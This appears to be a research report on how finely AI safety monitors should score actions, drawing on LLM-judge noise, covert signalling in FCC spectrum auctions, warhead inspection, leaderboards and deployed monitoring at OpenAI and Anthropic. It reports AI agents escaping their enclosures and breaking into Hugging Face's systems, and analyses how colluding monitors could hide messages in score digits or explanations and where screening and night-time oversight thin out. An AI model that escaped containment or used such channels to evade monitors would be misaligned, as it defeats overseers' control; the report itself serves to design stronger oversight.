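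Recorded probabilities also count towards a monitor's capacity. If a monitoring system asks for a yes-or-no verdict but stores the probability of "yes" to three decimal places, the output has 1,001 possible values and can carry almost 10 bits, more than a whole-number score from 0 to 100. The one-bit limit applies only if the system discards the probability, or rounds it to two values, before anyone can read it. Auditors who want a fine ranking can use this probability without asking the monitor to print a number.

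### How much scores vary from run to run

An AI judge does not always give the same score to an identical request. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports that a judge scored 312 machine-made copies of tables three times each, and all three scores agreed for 69% of the copies. Across all copies, the difference between the highest and lowest score averaged 2.58 points, but it was at least 10 points for about one in 20 and reached 25 points in the worst case.

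Frequent agreement can also make a judge look more precise than it is, because a judge that uses few values will often repeat a score by chance. The 312 copies were eight successive versions of each of 39 tables, and the judge ranked each table's versions quite differently across three runs. The rankings scored 0.36 on a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.33 for three unrelated ones, though ties may have lowered the figure. The judge picked the same version or versions as best in all three runs for only 16 of the 39 tables.

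Verdicts also vary between repeated runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better reply in each of 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the answers disagreed with the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Half of the pairs produced very few reversals, while others split almost evenly. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality to make the test hard. The order of the replies was also shuffled, so some of the reversals probably reflect a preference for a position. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it.

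People who run benchmarks can tolerate a lot of this noise because they care about averages. In the Arena-Hard test, an unchanged rerun moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for models in public administration, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The averages were steady enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other. Auditors need to know which individual actions belong in the top 200, so it would matter a great deal to them if a fifth of individual outcomes changed between runs.

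### Steps smaller than the noise

Run-to-run noise limits how many levels are worth having. Let σ be the standard deviation of a monitor's scores when it scores the same action repeatedly, and let Δ be the step between neighbouring levels. Rounding to the nearest level moves a score by up to half a step in either direction. If all such shifts are about equally likely, they have a variance of Δ²/12. The variances of two unrelated errors add up, so the typical error in a rounded score is

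√(σ² + Δ²/12).

When the step is as large as the noise σ, the total error is √(1 + 1/12) ≈ 1.04 times σ, so rounding increases the error by about 4%. Halving the step reduces the increase to about 1%, and finer steps can remove only that 1%.

The effect on audits is similar. In the audit example, scores for harmless actions have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a quarter of their variance is run-to-run noise, so σ is 0.5, and the same noise affects the bad actions. In the last column of the table, the audit cutoff of 2.07 falls in the middle of a step, where ties do the most damage or close to it.

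| Step | Increase in typical error | Bad actions caught in 200 audits |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the noise (0.05) | 0.04% | 9.4 |
| Half the noise (0.25) | 1% | 9.3 |
| Equal to the noise (0.5) | 4% | 8.9 |
| Twice the noise (1.0) | 15% | 7.7 |

Steps about half the size of the noise are therefore fine enough for ranking. If a judge's repeated scores on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, steps of 5 points would preserve nearly all of its ranking. The scale would then have 21 levels, so each score could carry 4.39 bits instead of 6.66.

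Reducing noise in the scores helps auditors catch more bad actions than refining the scale does, by a wide margin. If the monitor in the example scored every action five times and auditors ranked the averages, they would catch 11.3 bad actions instead of 9.4. With unlimited repetition, they would catch 11.8. If a monitor writes no explanation, averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, has much the same effect in a single run, because repeated random draws from those probabilities would converge to that average.

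Averaging repeated scores removes only the errors that change from run to run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, warns that averaging makes scores stable without making them more accurate. Two graders whose rankings agreed equally well with human rankings differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Uniform strictness doesn't change a ranking, but if a monitor consistently underrates one kind of bad action, repeating the scoring won't correct the error.

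Overseers can measure σ by scoring a sample of actions twice and dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2. The sample should come from near the audit cutoff, where the ranking matters. Noise that comes in jumps may barely affect the scores of obviously harmless actions, so averaging over all of a day's actions could make the monitor look far more consistent than it is near the cutoff.

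### From text quality to suspicion

Nearly all of these experiments measure judgements of text quality or a model's confidence in its own answers. Models' tendencies when printing numbers, such as favouring multiples of five, seem likely to carry over to suspicion scores, but the number of useful levels may not. Li and colleagues found that agreement between models was 0.96 on the toxicity of a statement but only 0.57 on the quality of a summary. Agreement on suspicion could be closer to either figure, depending on whether the monitor is looking for a leaked document or a subtle flaw in a program.

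The tests also measure something different from audit ranking. Wang, Zhang and Choi's judges had to order two replies to the same prompt, whereas a monitor has to rank thousands of different things, such as a deleted log file and a strangely worded email. And Li and colleagues' measure of agreement penalizes a judge that scores everything one point too high, although this wouldn't change the order in which auditors check items.

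Radiologists face a task more like a monitor's, since they search many normal scans for a few abnormal ones. They have standard reporting categories, such as BI-RADS for breast imaging, but researchers sometimes ask them for a confidence score from 1 to 100 to draw a smoother ROC curve. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a paper on scans of the colon, acknowledges that such scores can give a study more statistical power, but objects that radiologists have trouble assigning scores that correspond to nothing in their normal work. The thresholds on the resulting curve are then "virtual operating points", which may not match any decision a doctor would make. This objection concerns how to interpret the scores and doesn't settle which kind of scale finds more disease. A monitor's 0–100 score could have the same weakness if nobody has defined the difference between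 a 62 and a 67.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a certain share of harmless cases gets the highest possible score, no threshold can flag anything at a lower false-positive rate than that share. In the audit example, if 3% of harmless actions scored 10 out of 10, about 300 of them would tie with the worst of the bad actions, and auditors with time for 200 would have to choose at random among all the actions scoring 10. Ties just below a threshold can make a monitor flag fewer actions than its false-positive limit allows. If 1% of harmless actions scored 9 or more and 6% scored 8 or more, a monitor allowed a 5% false-positive rate would have to set its threshold at 9 and use only a fifth of that allowance, unless it flagged some of the 8s at random.

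## Evidence from auctions, arms inspection and online scoring services

People in several other fields have limited an output to stop it from carrying unwanted information. The US communications regulator restricted the bids companies could make for radio licences, and weapons inspectors agreed to see a coloured light instead of a measurement. Organizers of machine-learning competitions and companies that sell predictions have held back parts of their scores. In each case, there is a record of what honest users lost because of the change and what unwanted information still got through.

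### Spare digits in spectrum auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies in 1994. Companies bid in rounds on many licences at once, and bidding stayed open on all of them until a round passed with no new bid. After each round the FCC published every bid and the name of the company that made it. A bid could be any whole number of dollars above a minimum, which was usually 5% to 15% more than the highest bid so far.

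In the FCC spectrum auction of 1996–97, many bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so the last three digits cost a bidder almost nothing. Three digits have 1,000 possible values, or almost 10 bits, which is enough to name any of the auction's 493 numbered markets. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched the auction's 23,157 bids and found companies apparently using the digits to tell rivals which market to leave. USWest and McLeod were both bidding for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid for 35 rounds. McLeod had to raise its bid by $58,000 to get Waterloo back. USWest did the same in other markets that McLeod held, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

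Cramton and Schwartz counted 37 episodes of such retaliation, 23 of them with a market number in the digits of a bid. About 0.4% of all bids carried a coded number. Six of the 153 bidders retaliated regularly and won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered.

The signals' cost to the public is less clear. Licences won directly after a successful signal sold for an estimated $12 million to $18 million less than they otherwise would have, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But on two of the three frequency blocks, the six signalling companies paid $3.06 per person covered while the others paid $4.41, after adjustment for differences between markets. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation held prices down even where nobody had to carry it out. They acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial, and the six companies may have paid less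 for other reasons.

One bidder, High Plains, complained during the auction that a rival, Mercury, had used the digits to warn it off Lubbock, Texas. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Reconsideration* (1997), Mercury admitted using the numbers, said many others did too, and believed the rules allowed it. The FCC told all the bidders about the complaint in December 1996, and Mercury stopped signalling. The FCC later proposed to fine Mercury $650,000 but let it have its licences. Mercury and two other companies also settled lawsuits over coded bids without admitting or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998).

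So exposure stopped at least one bidder from using coded bids before the FCC changed the bidding rules. It helped that the code was easy to read, since every bid was public and the market numbers were on a published list. A code that two copies of a model happened to share would be much harder to spot.

### A menu of nine bids

The FCC soon stopped bidders from choosing the spare digits. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes how bidders in later auctions had to choose from a short menu, typically of nine amounts: the minimum bid, and bids 10%, 20% and so on above it. A choice among the roughly 300,000 whole-dollar bids between $300,000 and $600,000 could carry about 18 bits, while a choice among nine carries at most 3.2.

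| Auction | Permitted bids | Names published each round | Bids at exactly the minimum | Bids more than 5% above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any whole-dollar amount above the minimum | Yes | 51.3% | 4.3% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Menu of nine | Yes | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| AWS-1, 2006 | Menu of nine | Yes | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | Menu of one or three | No | 99.97% | 0.03% |

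The menu seems to have done honest bidders little harm. In the C block auction, 44% of bids were above the minimum by 5% or less, and the menu removed these small differences. Some had an innocent use. In the auction that Cramton and Schwartz studied, 1,551 bids ended in the digit 1, probably because bidders hoped to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. With a menu, two companies that both want to bid just over the minimum will tie, and the auctioneer needs another way to choose between them. But the menu also stopped bidders from accidentally adding a zero and bidding ten times what they intended, which had happened several times.

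Once bidders had the menu, they chose the lowest amount about 99% of the time in both Auction 35 and AWS-1. At that rate, the amount of a bid carries at most 0.15 bits of information on average. Bajari and Yeo warn against crediting the menu alone, because the C block auction also had many small bidders and no minimum opening bids. The figure for 2008 is also partly automatic, since a bidder offered only one amount had to choose it.

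The menu did not stop retaliation, because a company could still choose which licence to bid on. In the AWS-1 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii. In response, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, a licence Cavalier had held for 55 rounds. T-Mobile never bid on Columbia before or after that. Cavalier took Columbia back and then left Hawaii alone. The auction offered 1,122 licences, so the choice of one could carry about 10 bits, as much as the three digits had. It was a more expensive way to send a message, because T-Mobile might have had to pay for Columbia.

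In Cramton and Schwartz's figures, retaliation with a market number in the bid's digits won the disputed licence in 12 of 23 episodes, and retaliation without one won it in 7 of 14. The comparison is rough, because they searched for coded bids over more of the auction and left out many ambiguous cases without a code. Still, the digits do not appear to have added much to a threat that the rival could understand anyway.

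In the 700 MHz auction in 2008, the FCC also hid bidders' names and published only the highest bid on each licence. Bajari and Yeo searched for patterns that looked like retaliation. By their strictest definition they found 17, compared with 38 in the AWS-1 auction, even though the 700 MHz auction had more than twice as many bids. By their loosest definition the number fell only from 317 to 275. Bidders who could not see names could not know whom to punish, so many of the 275 patterns were probably coincidences, as were some of the 317. Bajari and Yeo do not regard the drop as conclusive.

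Hiding names harmed honest bidders more obviously than the menu did. MetroPCS argued that small companies needed to know who else was bidding, because seeing well-known rivals in the auction reassured their lenders about what a licence was worth. Cramton, writing for AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. The FCC had earlier planned to hide the names in the AWS-1 auction only if competition looked weak, which it defined as bidders qualifying to bid for less than three times the licences on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public.

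The FCC still limits what bidders see. For an auction of licences scheduled to begin in June 2026, the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) told clients to expect the FCC's standard "limited information" rules along with its ban on communicating about bids. The bid menu had removed the easiest way for bidders to signal each other, and the FCC then had to deal with who could see the remaining information. Thirty years of auctions therefore give some support to the view that who sees an output matters as much as how finely it is graded.

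### A green light for a warhead

A country that has promised to dismantle nuclear warheads may have to show foreign inspectors that a sealed container holds one. A detector outside the container could confirm this by recording a gamma-ray spectrum, which counts the gamma rays at each of thousands of energies. But a detailed spectrum can also reveal secrets of the weapon's design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries with nuclear weapons from helping others acquire them.

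Engineers have dealt with this by putting an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. This closed device takes the measurement, compares it with criteria both sides agreed on beforehand, and shows a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. An American demonstration for Russian visitors in 2000 used a separate pair of lights for each of six properties, such as whether plutonium was present and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. Six pass-or-fail results have 64 combinations, so the display carried at most 6 bits.

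An inspector who sees only a red or green light loses most of what makes a measurement persuasive. A red light could mean a fake warhead, a faulty detector or too much background radiation, and the inspector has no data to tell which. A green light doesn't show whether the object passed easily or barely. The inspector also can't notice anything the criteria left out, so a decoy made to satisfy all of them would pass.

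The inspector still learns something from the light, because green for mass means that the mass is above the threshold. If inspectors could choose a new threshold for each measurement, ten measurements would narrow the mass to about a thousandth of its original range. The two sides therefore fix the thresholds in advance, well away from the true values.

Both sides also have to trust the device. The host fears that it might store or transmit the spectrum, while the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green. It helps to design the device jointly from simple parts and test it on harmless radioactive sources that ought to pass or fail. The two sides can also build ten identical copies and let the inspector pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. A host who tampered with one copy would have a one in ten chance of having it used undetected, and a host who tampered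 with all ten would be caught.

After the inspection, the copy that measured the warhead may contain secret data, so the host will usually refuse to let it leave, and the inspector can't take it apart to check for hidden functions. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reduced this worry by building a device around a 1970s processor. The designers of a chip for early home computers would not have hidden a function in it for cheating at warhead inspections decades later.

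*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes avoiding the secret measurement. The host preloads the detectors with a hidden pattern that exactly complements the one a genuine warhead would produce. If the inspected object matches, the two add up to a uniform count that contains no information about the design. The method needs a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. An AI monitor could hardly work this way, because it has to read an action in full to judge it.

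### The Ladder and its release of new scores

In many machine-learning competitions, contestants submit predictions for test cases whose answers they can't see. A public leaderboard then shows each submission's error rate, often to several decimal places. Every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Someone could submit thousands of random guesses, keep those that happened to do slightly better than chance, and combine them. The combined submission would climb the leaderboard without being any better at predicting new cases.

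*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that reports far less. It compares each submission with the contestant's best published error so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set step η, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the contestant sees the previous best error.

Suppose η is 0.01 and a contestant makes 10,000 submissions. Every published error is at least 0.01 below the one before, so there can be only about 100 new scores. A list of which submissions produced a new score, and what each score was, describes everything the contestant saw. Each entry has about 10,000 × 100, or a million, possibilities, so it takes 20 bits. The whole history therefore carries at most about 2,000 bits, while 10,000 ordinary scores on a 101-level scale could carry 66,600.

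Blum and Hardt use this small number of histories to prove their guarantee. If a contestant fixed all the submissions in advance, a large test set would be very unlikely to overstate the performance of any one of them by much, and the organizer could add up those small risks across submissions. A contestant who reacts to scores could make different submissions after every possible history, so the organizer has to add up the risks for all of them. With b bits of feedback there are at most 2^b histories, the same factor that limited the guesser earlier in the report.

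Let n be the number of test cases and k the number of submissions. Apart from a constant factor, the leaderboard's best score will very probably differ from the true error of the best submission so far by no more than

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The cube root comes from a compromise over the step size η, since a larger step means fewer histories but coarser scores. Ignoring logarithms and constants, about 1/η bits of feedback can make a score misleading by about √(1/(ηn)). The total error is smallest when this amount is about equal to η, so η³ is about 1/n.

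This guarantee weakens only slightly as the number of submissions grows. With 10,000 test cases, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the bound by about 13%. On an ordinary leaderboard with k submissions and n test cases, the distortion a contestant can produce grows with √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large, until the score reaches its limit.

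This gives honest contestants less feedback. If a new idea scores worse than the old one, they can't tell by how much. The formula also gives a step of nearly 5 percentage points for 10,000 test cases, which is too coarse to be useful in a contest decided by fractions of a point. Blum and Hardt therefore offered another version that chooses its step from the data. When they replayed the submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, this version changed the top of the ranking only slightly.

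*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later showed that a determined contestant could still get misleading scores from the original Ladder, and that adding randomness gave a better guarantee. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign that repeated submissions had distorted the results, although those contests used ordinary leaderboards. The worst case that the Ladder protects against seems to be rare among people trying to win a prize, but this is weak reassurance about a model that might be searching for such a case.

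### Prediction services that returned only a label

Companies that sell predictions used to give customers precise confidence scores, such as a probability of 0.93714 that a photograph showed a cat. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that customers could use these scores to reconstruct the model behind the service. The researchers made near-perfect copies of several kinds of model, including models hosted by Amazon and BigML.

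Exact confidence scores were so revealing because each one gives an equation in the model's unknown numbers. A simple model that weighs 50 features has 51 unknowns, so 51 well-chosen queries can be enough to recover them. If the service returns only "cat" or "not cat", each answer gives at most one bit, so determining all 51 numbers to 20 bits each takes at least 1,020 answers.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether coarser answers would prevent copying. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. A probability with two decimal places has 101 possible values, as many as a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Returning only labels made copying slower and more expensive, but customers could still copy the model.

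For some secrets, removing the scores gave hardly any protection. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) studied whether an outsider could tell if a particular record had been part of a model's training data. That would reveal a person's diagnosis if, for example, all the training data came from patients with one disease. Earlier methods relied on confidence scores, because models tend to give higher scores to examples they were trained on. Using only the model's labels, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did about as well by checking how easily small changes to a record changed its label. This let them estimate the missing confidence from several coarse answers. Only two of the defences they tested made a meaningful difference, and both changed the training so that the model retained less about individual records.

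These experiments are old for the field, and most used small models that sort inputs into a few classes. Later studies found some of the same effects in language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used access to token probabilities to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google restricted their services in response. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He et al., 2025) revisited the privacy question and found that, on five open models, a test using only generated text identified training data about as well as leading tests that used token probabilities. However, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had found that such tests usually did little better than chance, so matching them is a modest result.

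Customers who receive only labels can't rank cases, just as auditors can't when they receive only verdicts. A hospital, for example, can't pick out the 50 least certain scans for a doctor to review. The hospital has this problem every day, while someone copying the model has to pay for extra queries only once. Removing the scores therefore makes most sense when extra queries are expensive or the service limits them.

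### When the sender chooses the output

In three of these cases the output is calculated honestly, and the danger is that an outsider infers more from it than the owner intended, such as a leaderboard's test answers or a prediction service's training data. A colluding monitor would choose its scores to inform somebody, and a reader who knew its code could easily decode them. So the amount of information that outsiders extracted from each answer in the prediction experiments is a poor guide to how much such a monitor could send. But the Ladder's limit of 2,000 bits would hold even if the program computing the errors manipulated them, provided a separate program enforced the rule for publishing them.

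The outsiders could also send a prediction service any query they liked and see every answer, whereas a monitored model may see few scores or none.

Spectrum bidders are the closest match to AI monitors because they chose their own outputs. But they were rivals who had to threaten each other to reach an understanding. Their threats cost money, and a regulator could fine them. Two copies of one model might have no conflict to settle, and a monitor loses nothing by giving a misleading score. The low share of coded bids in the auctions is therefore no evidence that colluding monitors would signal rarely.

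Warhead inspectors came closest to solving the problem of trust because they could use a device simple enough for both sides to take apart. Nobody can inspect a language model that thoroughly, but overseers could read every line of the short program that rejects any score outside the permitted levels.

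## Practice: how deployed AI monitoring and tax audits grade cases

AI companies now monitor their own agents every day, and some have published how their monitors grade what they read. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of its most capable models at the time. It read each trajectory, the full record of what an agent saw and did during a task, and assigned a severity level to anything concerning. In five months it read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, and OpenAI found no real case at the highest level.

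If "tens of millions" means 20 million to 90 million, between one trajectory in 20,000 and one in 90,000 raised a moderate alert. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read them all, so ties within the moderate level do almost no harm. OpenAI said that the more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. If moderate alerts arrived at random around the clock, they would come 3.6 hours apart on average, and reviewers would seldom have two to rank at once.

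Order within a level would matter if OpenAI checked more than the alerts. If reviewers could check 200 trajectories a day, they would finish the moderate alerts and have 193 checks left for at least 130,000 other trajectories. If the next level down held 2,000 of those (an invented figure), they could check only about one in ten, chosen at random.

The highest level has not yet helped with ranking because it has contained no real cases. Finding none in 20 million trajectories is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 7 million, but this rate covers only cases that the monitor would recognise.

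The monitor was also closely related to the agents it watched. In a public discussion of the system, an OpenAI researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and said that several monitors, some of them older models, read every trajectory. In the audit example, combining monitors was one of the uses where fine scores helped most.

### Yes-or-no decisions in a row

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. The business news outlet NDTV Profit describes what each layer does.

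| Stage | What it examines | Where a flagged case goes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Layer 1 |
| Layer 1, model reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Layer 2 |
| Layer 2, investigating agent | The whole sequence of events, sometimes by running code in isolation | Layer 3 for sensitive work, otherwise possibly straight to people |
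| Layer 3, automated investigation | Network logs, system data and past incidents, compared with the agent's own records | People, if the evidence justifies it |

The probes take little compute, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. It sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, directly to the model reviewer, without the probes.

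Each stage decides whether a case goes further, so the point where a case stops works as a grade. There are five grades, because a case can stop at any of the four stages or reach a person. If every stage used the same score, each with a higher threshold than the last, the result would be a five-level score. But OpenAI's later stages look at more evidence, so they can correct the earlier order, and a case that barely got past the probes can still turn out to be the worst of the day.

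The first screen has to be sensitive because later stages never see the cases it drops. Suppose the first screen is the monitor from the audit example, and the actions it flags are reviewed by a better monitor, for which bad actions have a mean score of 3 instead of 2. The two monitors make independent errors. The second monitor also gives a yes or no, with its threshold set so that 200 actions reach the auditors.

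| Threshold of the first screen | Actions the reviewer must read | Bad actions among them | Bad actions caught in 200 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first screen | 10,000 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 0 | 5,010 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 3,098 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| 1.0 | 1,600 | 16.8 | 16.2 |
| 1.5 | 681 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| 2.07 | 200 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

With a screen at 0.5, the reviewer reads less than a third of the actions, and the auditors catch slightly more bad actions than with the reviewer alone, because both monitors must now flag an action. A screen at 2.07 discards more than half of the bad actions before the reviewer sees them. If both monitors fully scored all 10,000 actions and the auditors added the scores with the best weights, they would catch 18.7 bad actions. Two yes-or-no decisions with well-chosen thresholds therefore provide most of the benefit of a fine combined ranking, with far less for the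 reviewer to read. The gain would be smaller if the monitors made the same errors, and each stage's threshold can drift.

OpenAI's LASER method similarly pairs logistic classifiers, which are simple statistical models that need little compute, with reasoning models, which need much more, to find the data most worth using in safety evaluations.

Monitoring is ultimately limited by people's attention. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is on. But according to a Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping paging on at all hours for all its work. So the audit budget is effectively smaller at night.

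OpenAI also separates two kinds of case. At Layer 2, a security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent that has escaped its enclosure. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it isn't immediately dangerous. It would be hard to order both queues with a single score, because the most interesting case for a researcher may be harmless and the most urgent one may be a familiar fault.

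OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. In a live training run in September, they flagged another escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These results suggest the monitors are fast, but OpenAI ran the replay itself on an incident it already knew about, and the live case is a single success.

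The chain passes on few bits only if its stages share nothing beyond their decisions, and OpenAI's alignment reviewers also compare reports across cases. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, which an agent might notice. When a monitor flags an agent during training, OpenAI leaves the agent's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. The aim is to avoid teaching models to hide misconduct, but the policy also prevents the reward from revealing the monitor's judgment to the model.

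### What a random 5% can reveal

OpenAI also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI, the company does this because it is still checking whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Reviewing only flagged activity could reveal the probes' false alarms but not the cases they missed.

In the example with a first screen at 1.0, the screen stops 8,400 actions a day, 3.2 of them bad. A random 5% sample of these is 420 actions a day, which adds about a quarter to the reviewer's work. The sample contains a bad action about once every six days, so it is a poor way to catch bad actions but a better way to estimate how many the screen misses. After 100 days it would have turned up about 16 bad actions, and multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 320 misses, with a typical chance error of about 80.

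This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad action in the sample. If it recognised only half, the estimate would be half the true number, and the error would not be visible in the result. Having people review some of the sample would help, though they miss bad actions too.

A random sample is also useful when OpenAI counts alerts instead of ranking them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes tracking misalignment flags during training and using them to help decide whether to continue or change a run. A verdict can be enough to show whether the rate of flags is rising. But a rise could come from the model or from a change in how the screen treats its traffic, and a random sample helps distinguish the two. The volume of traffic is large, since monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools by November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

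### Anthropic's priority score

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a design that combines several kinds of grade. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe giving Claude a short instruction after each of its replies to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, its priority for human review and whether Claude refused. It adds one sentence of explanation.

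On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

A priority score is useful because a 1% false-positive rate still produces many false flags. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, 100 of them high-priority. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 and about 9,990 others. Reviewers who had time for 500 flags and chose them at random would find about 36 of the 780. If the priority score put the 94 high-priority conversations among the flags near the top, reviewers could read them all. The proportions here are invented, and the catch rates do not measure how well the priority score orders real flags.

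The explanatory sentence probably has the most room for hidden messages. By the earlier estimate of one bit per word, 20 words could carry 20 bits, about three times as much as a score from 0 to 100. But the explanation saves reviewers time by showing them why a conversation is in the queue.

Self-assessment is mainly meant to catch people who misuse Claude. If overseers used it to catch misbehaviour by Claude itself, Claude would be monitoring itself within the same conversation, so it would need no covert channel to cooperate with its monitor. The main worry would be leniency, since Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own actions. Comparing self-assessments with a separate classifier's results can expose some of that leniency.

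According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June 2026 and only flags conversations for later review, leaving blocking to other safeguards. Users do not see the assessments.

For businesses that do not want Anthropic to keep their data, the flags go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a service that looks for harmful patterns across several requests, each of which might look innocent alone. For each pattern it finds, it sends the customer's security team a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor responses. The conversations stay in the customer's own storage, where automated systems can read them but staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot. Unlike a weapons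 inspector who sees only a red light, the security team can go back to the conversations. Anthropic limited the record to protect customers' privacy, not because it feared collusion, but the design shows that a flag can be brief if its reader has the evidence elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's published practice resembles the first two layers at OpenAI. In early 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described a system in which probes screen for misuse and a language model examines the harder cases. Google DeepMind's screens only what the user sends, while Anthropic's also takes account of the reply.

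### How the US tax authority ranks returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has ranked tax returns for audit by computer for more than fifty years. One score, from a formula called the Discriminant Function System (DIF), rates a return's potential for a change in tax, based on past experience with similar returns. Another score rates the potential for unreported income. Experienced staff then screen the highest-scoring returns, choose some for audit and mark the items that need checking. Other audits start for different reasons, such as a return that doesn't match an employer's records.

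This system, a fine ranking followed by a human verdict, suits an agency whose budget changes a great deal. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the IRS audited 0.9% of individual returns for tax year 2010 and 0.25% for tax year 2019. A yes-or-no flag with a threshold set for the 2010 audit rate would have flagged 3.6 times as many returns as the IRS could audit at the 2019 rate.

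The IRS has not had to worry that its scores might pass information to anyone else. A fixed formula cannot collude, and US law lets the agency keep its selection standards secret, so taxpayers do not learn their scores.

### The chance of an error and its size

Tax researchers have studied a choice that AI companies also face: whether to rank cases by the probability of a problem or by its expected severity. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of being $500 short and another has a 20% chance of being $50,000 short. A model that predicts whether there is an underpayment ranks the first return higher. A model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because its expected underpayment is $10,000, compared with $450 for the first.

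In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues tested how the quantity a model predicts affects who gets audited, using IRS records that included random audits from 2010 to 2014. When they switched from predicting whether a taxpayer had underreported to predicting how much, audits shifted substantially towards people with high incomes and brought in more revenue. By contrast, more flexible models that still predicted only whether a taxpayer had underreported shifted audits from high earners to people with middle incomes.

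The choice of objective can also affect people whom nobody meant to single out. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record race. In their simulations, choosing returns to find the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Another objective, minimising the share of audits that found nothing to correct, counts a $50 error and a $50,000 error as equal successes, and it tended to raise those rates.

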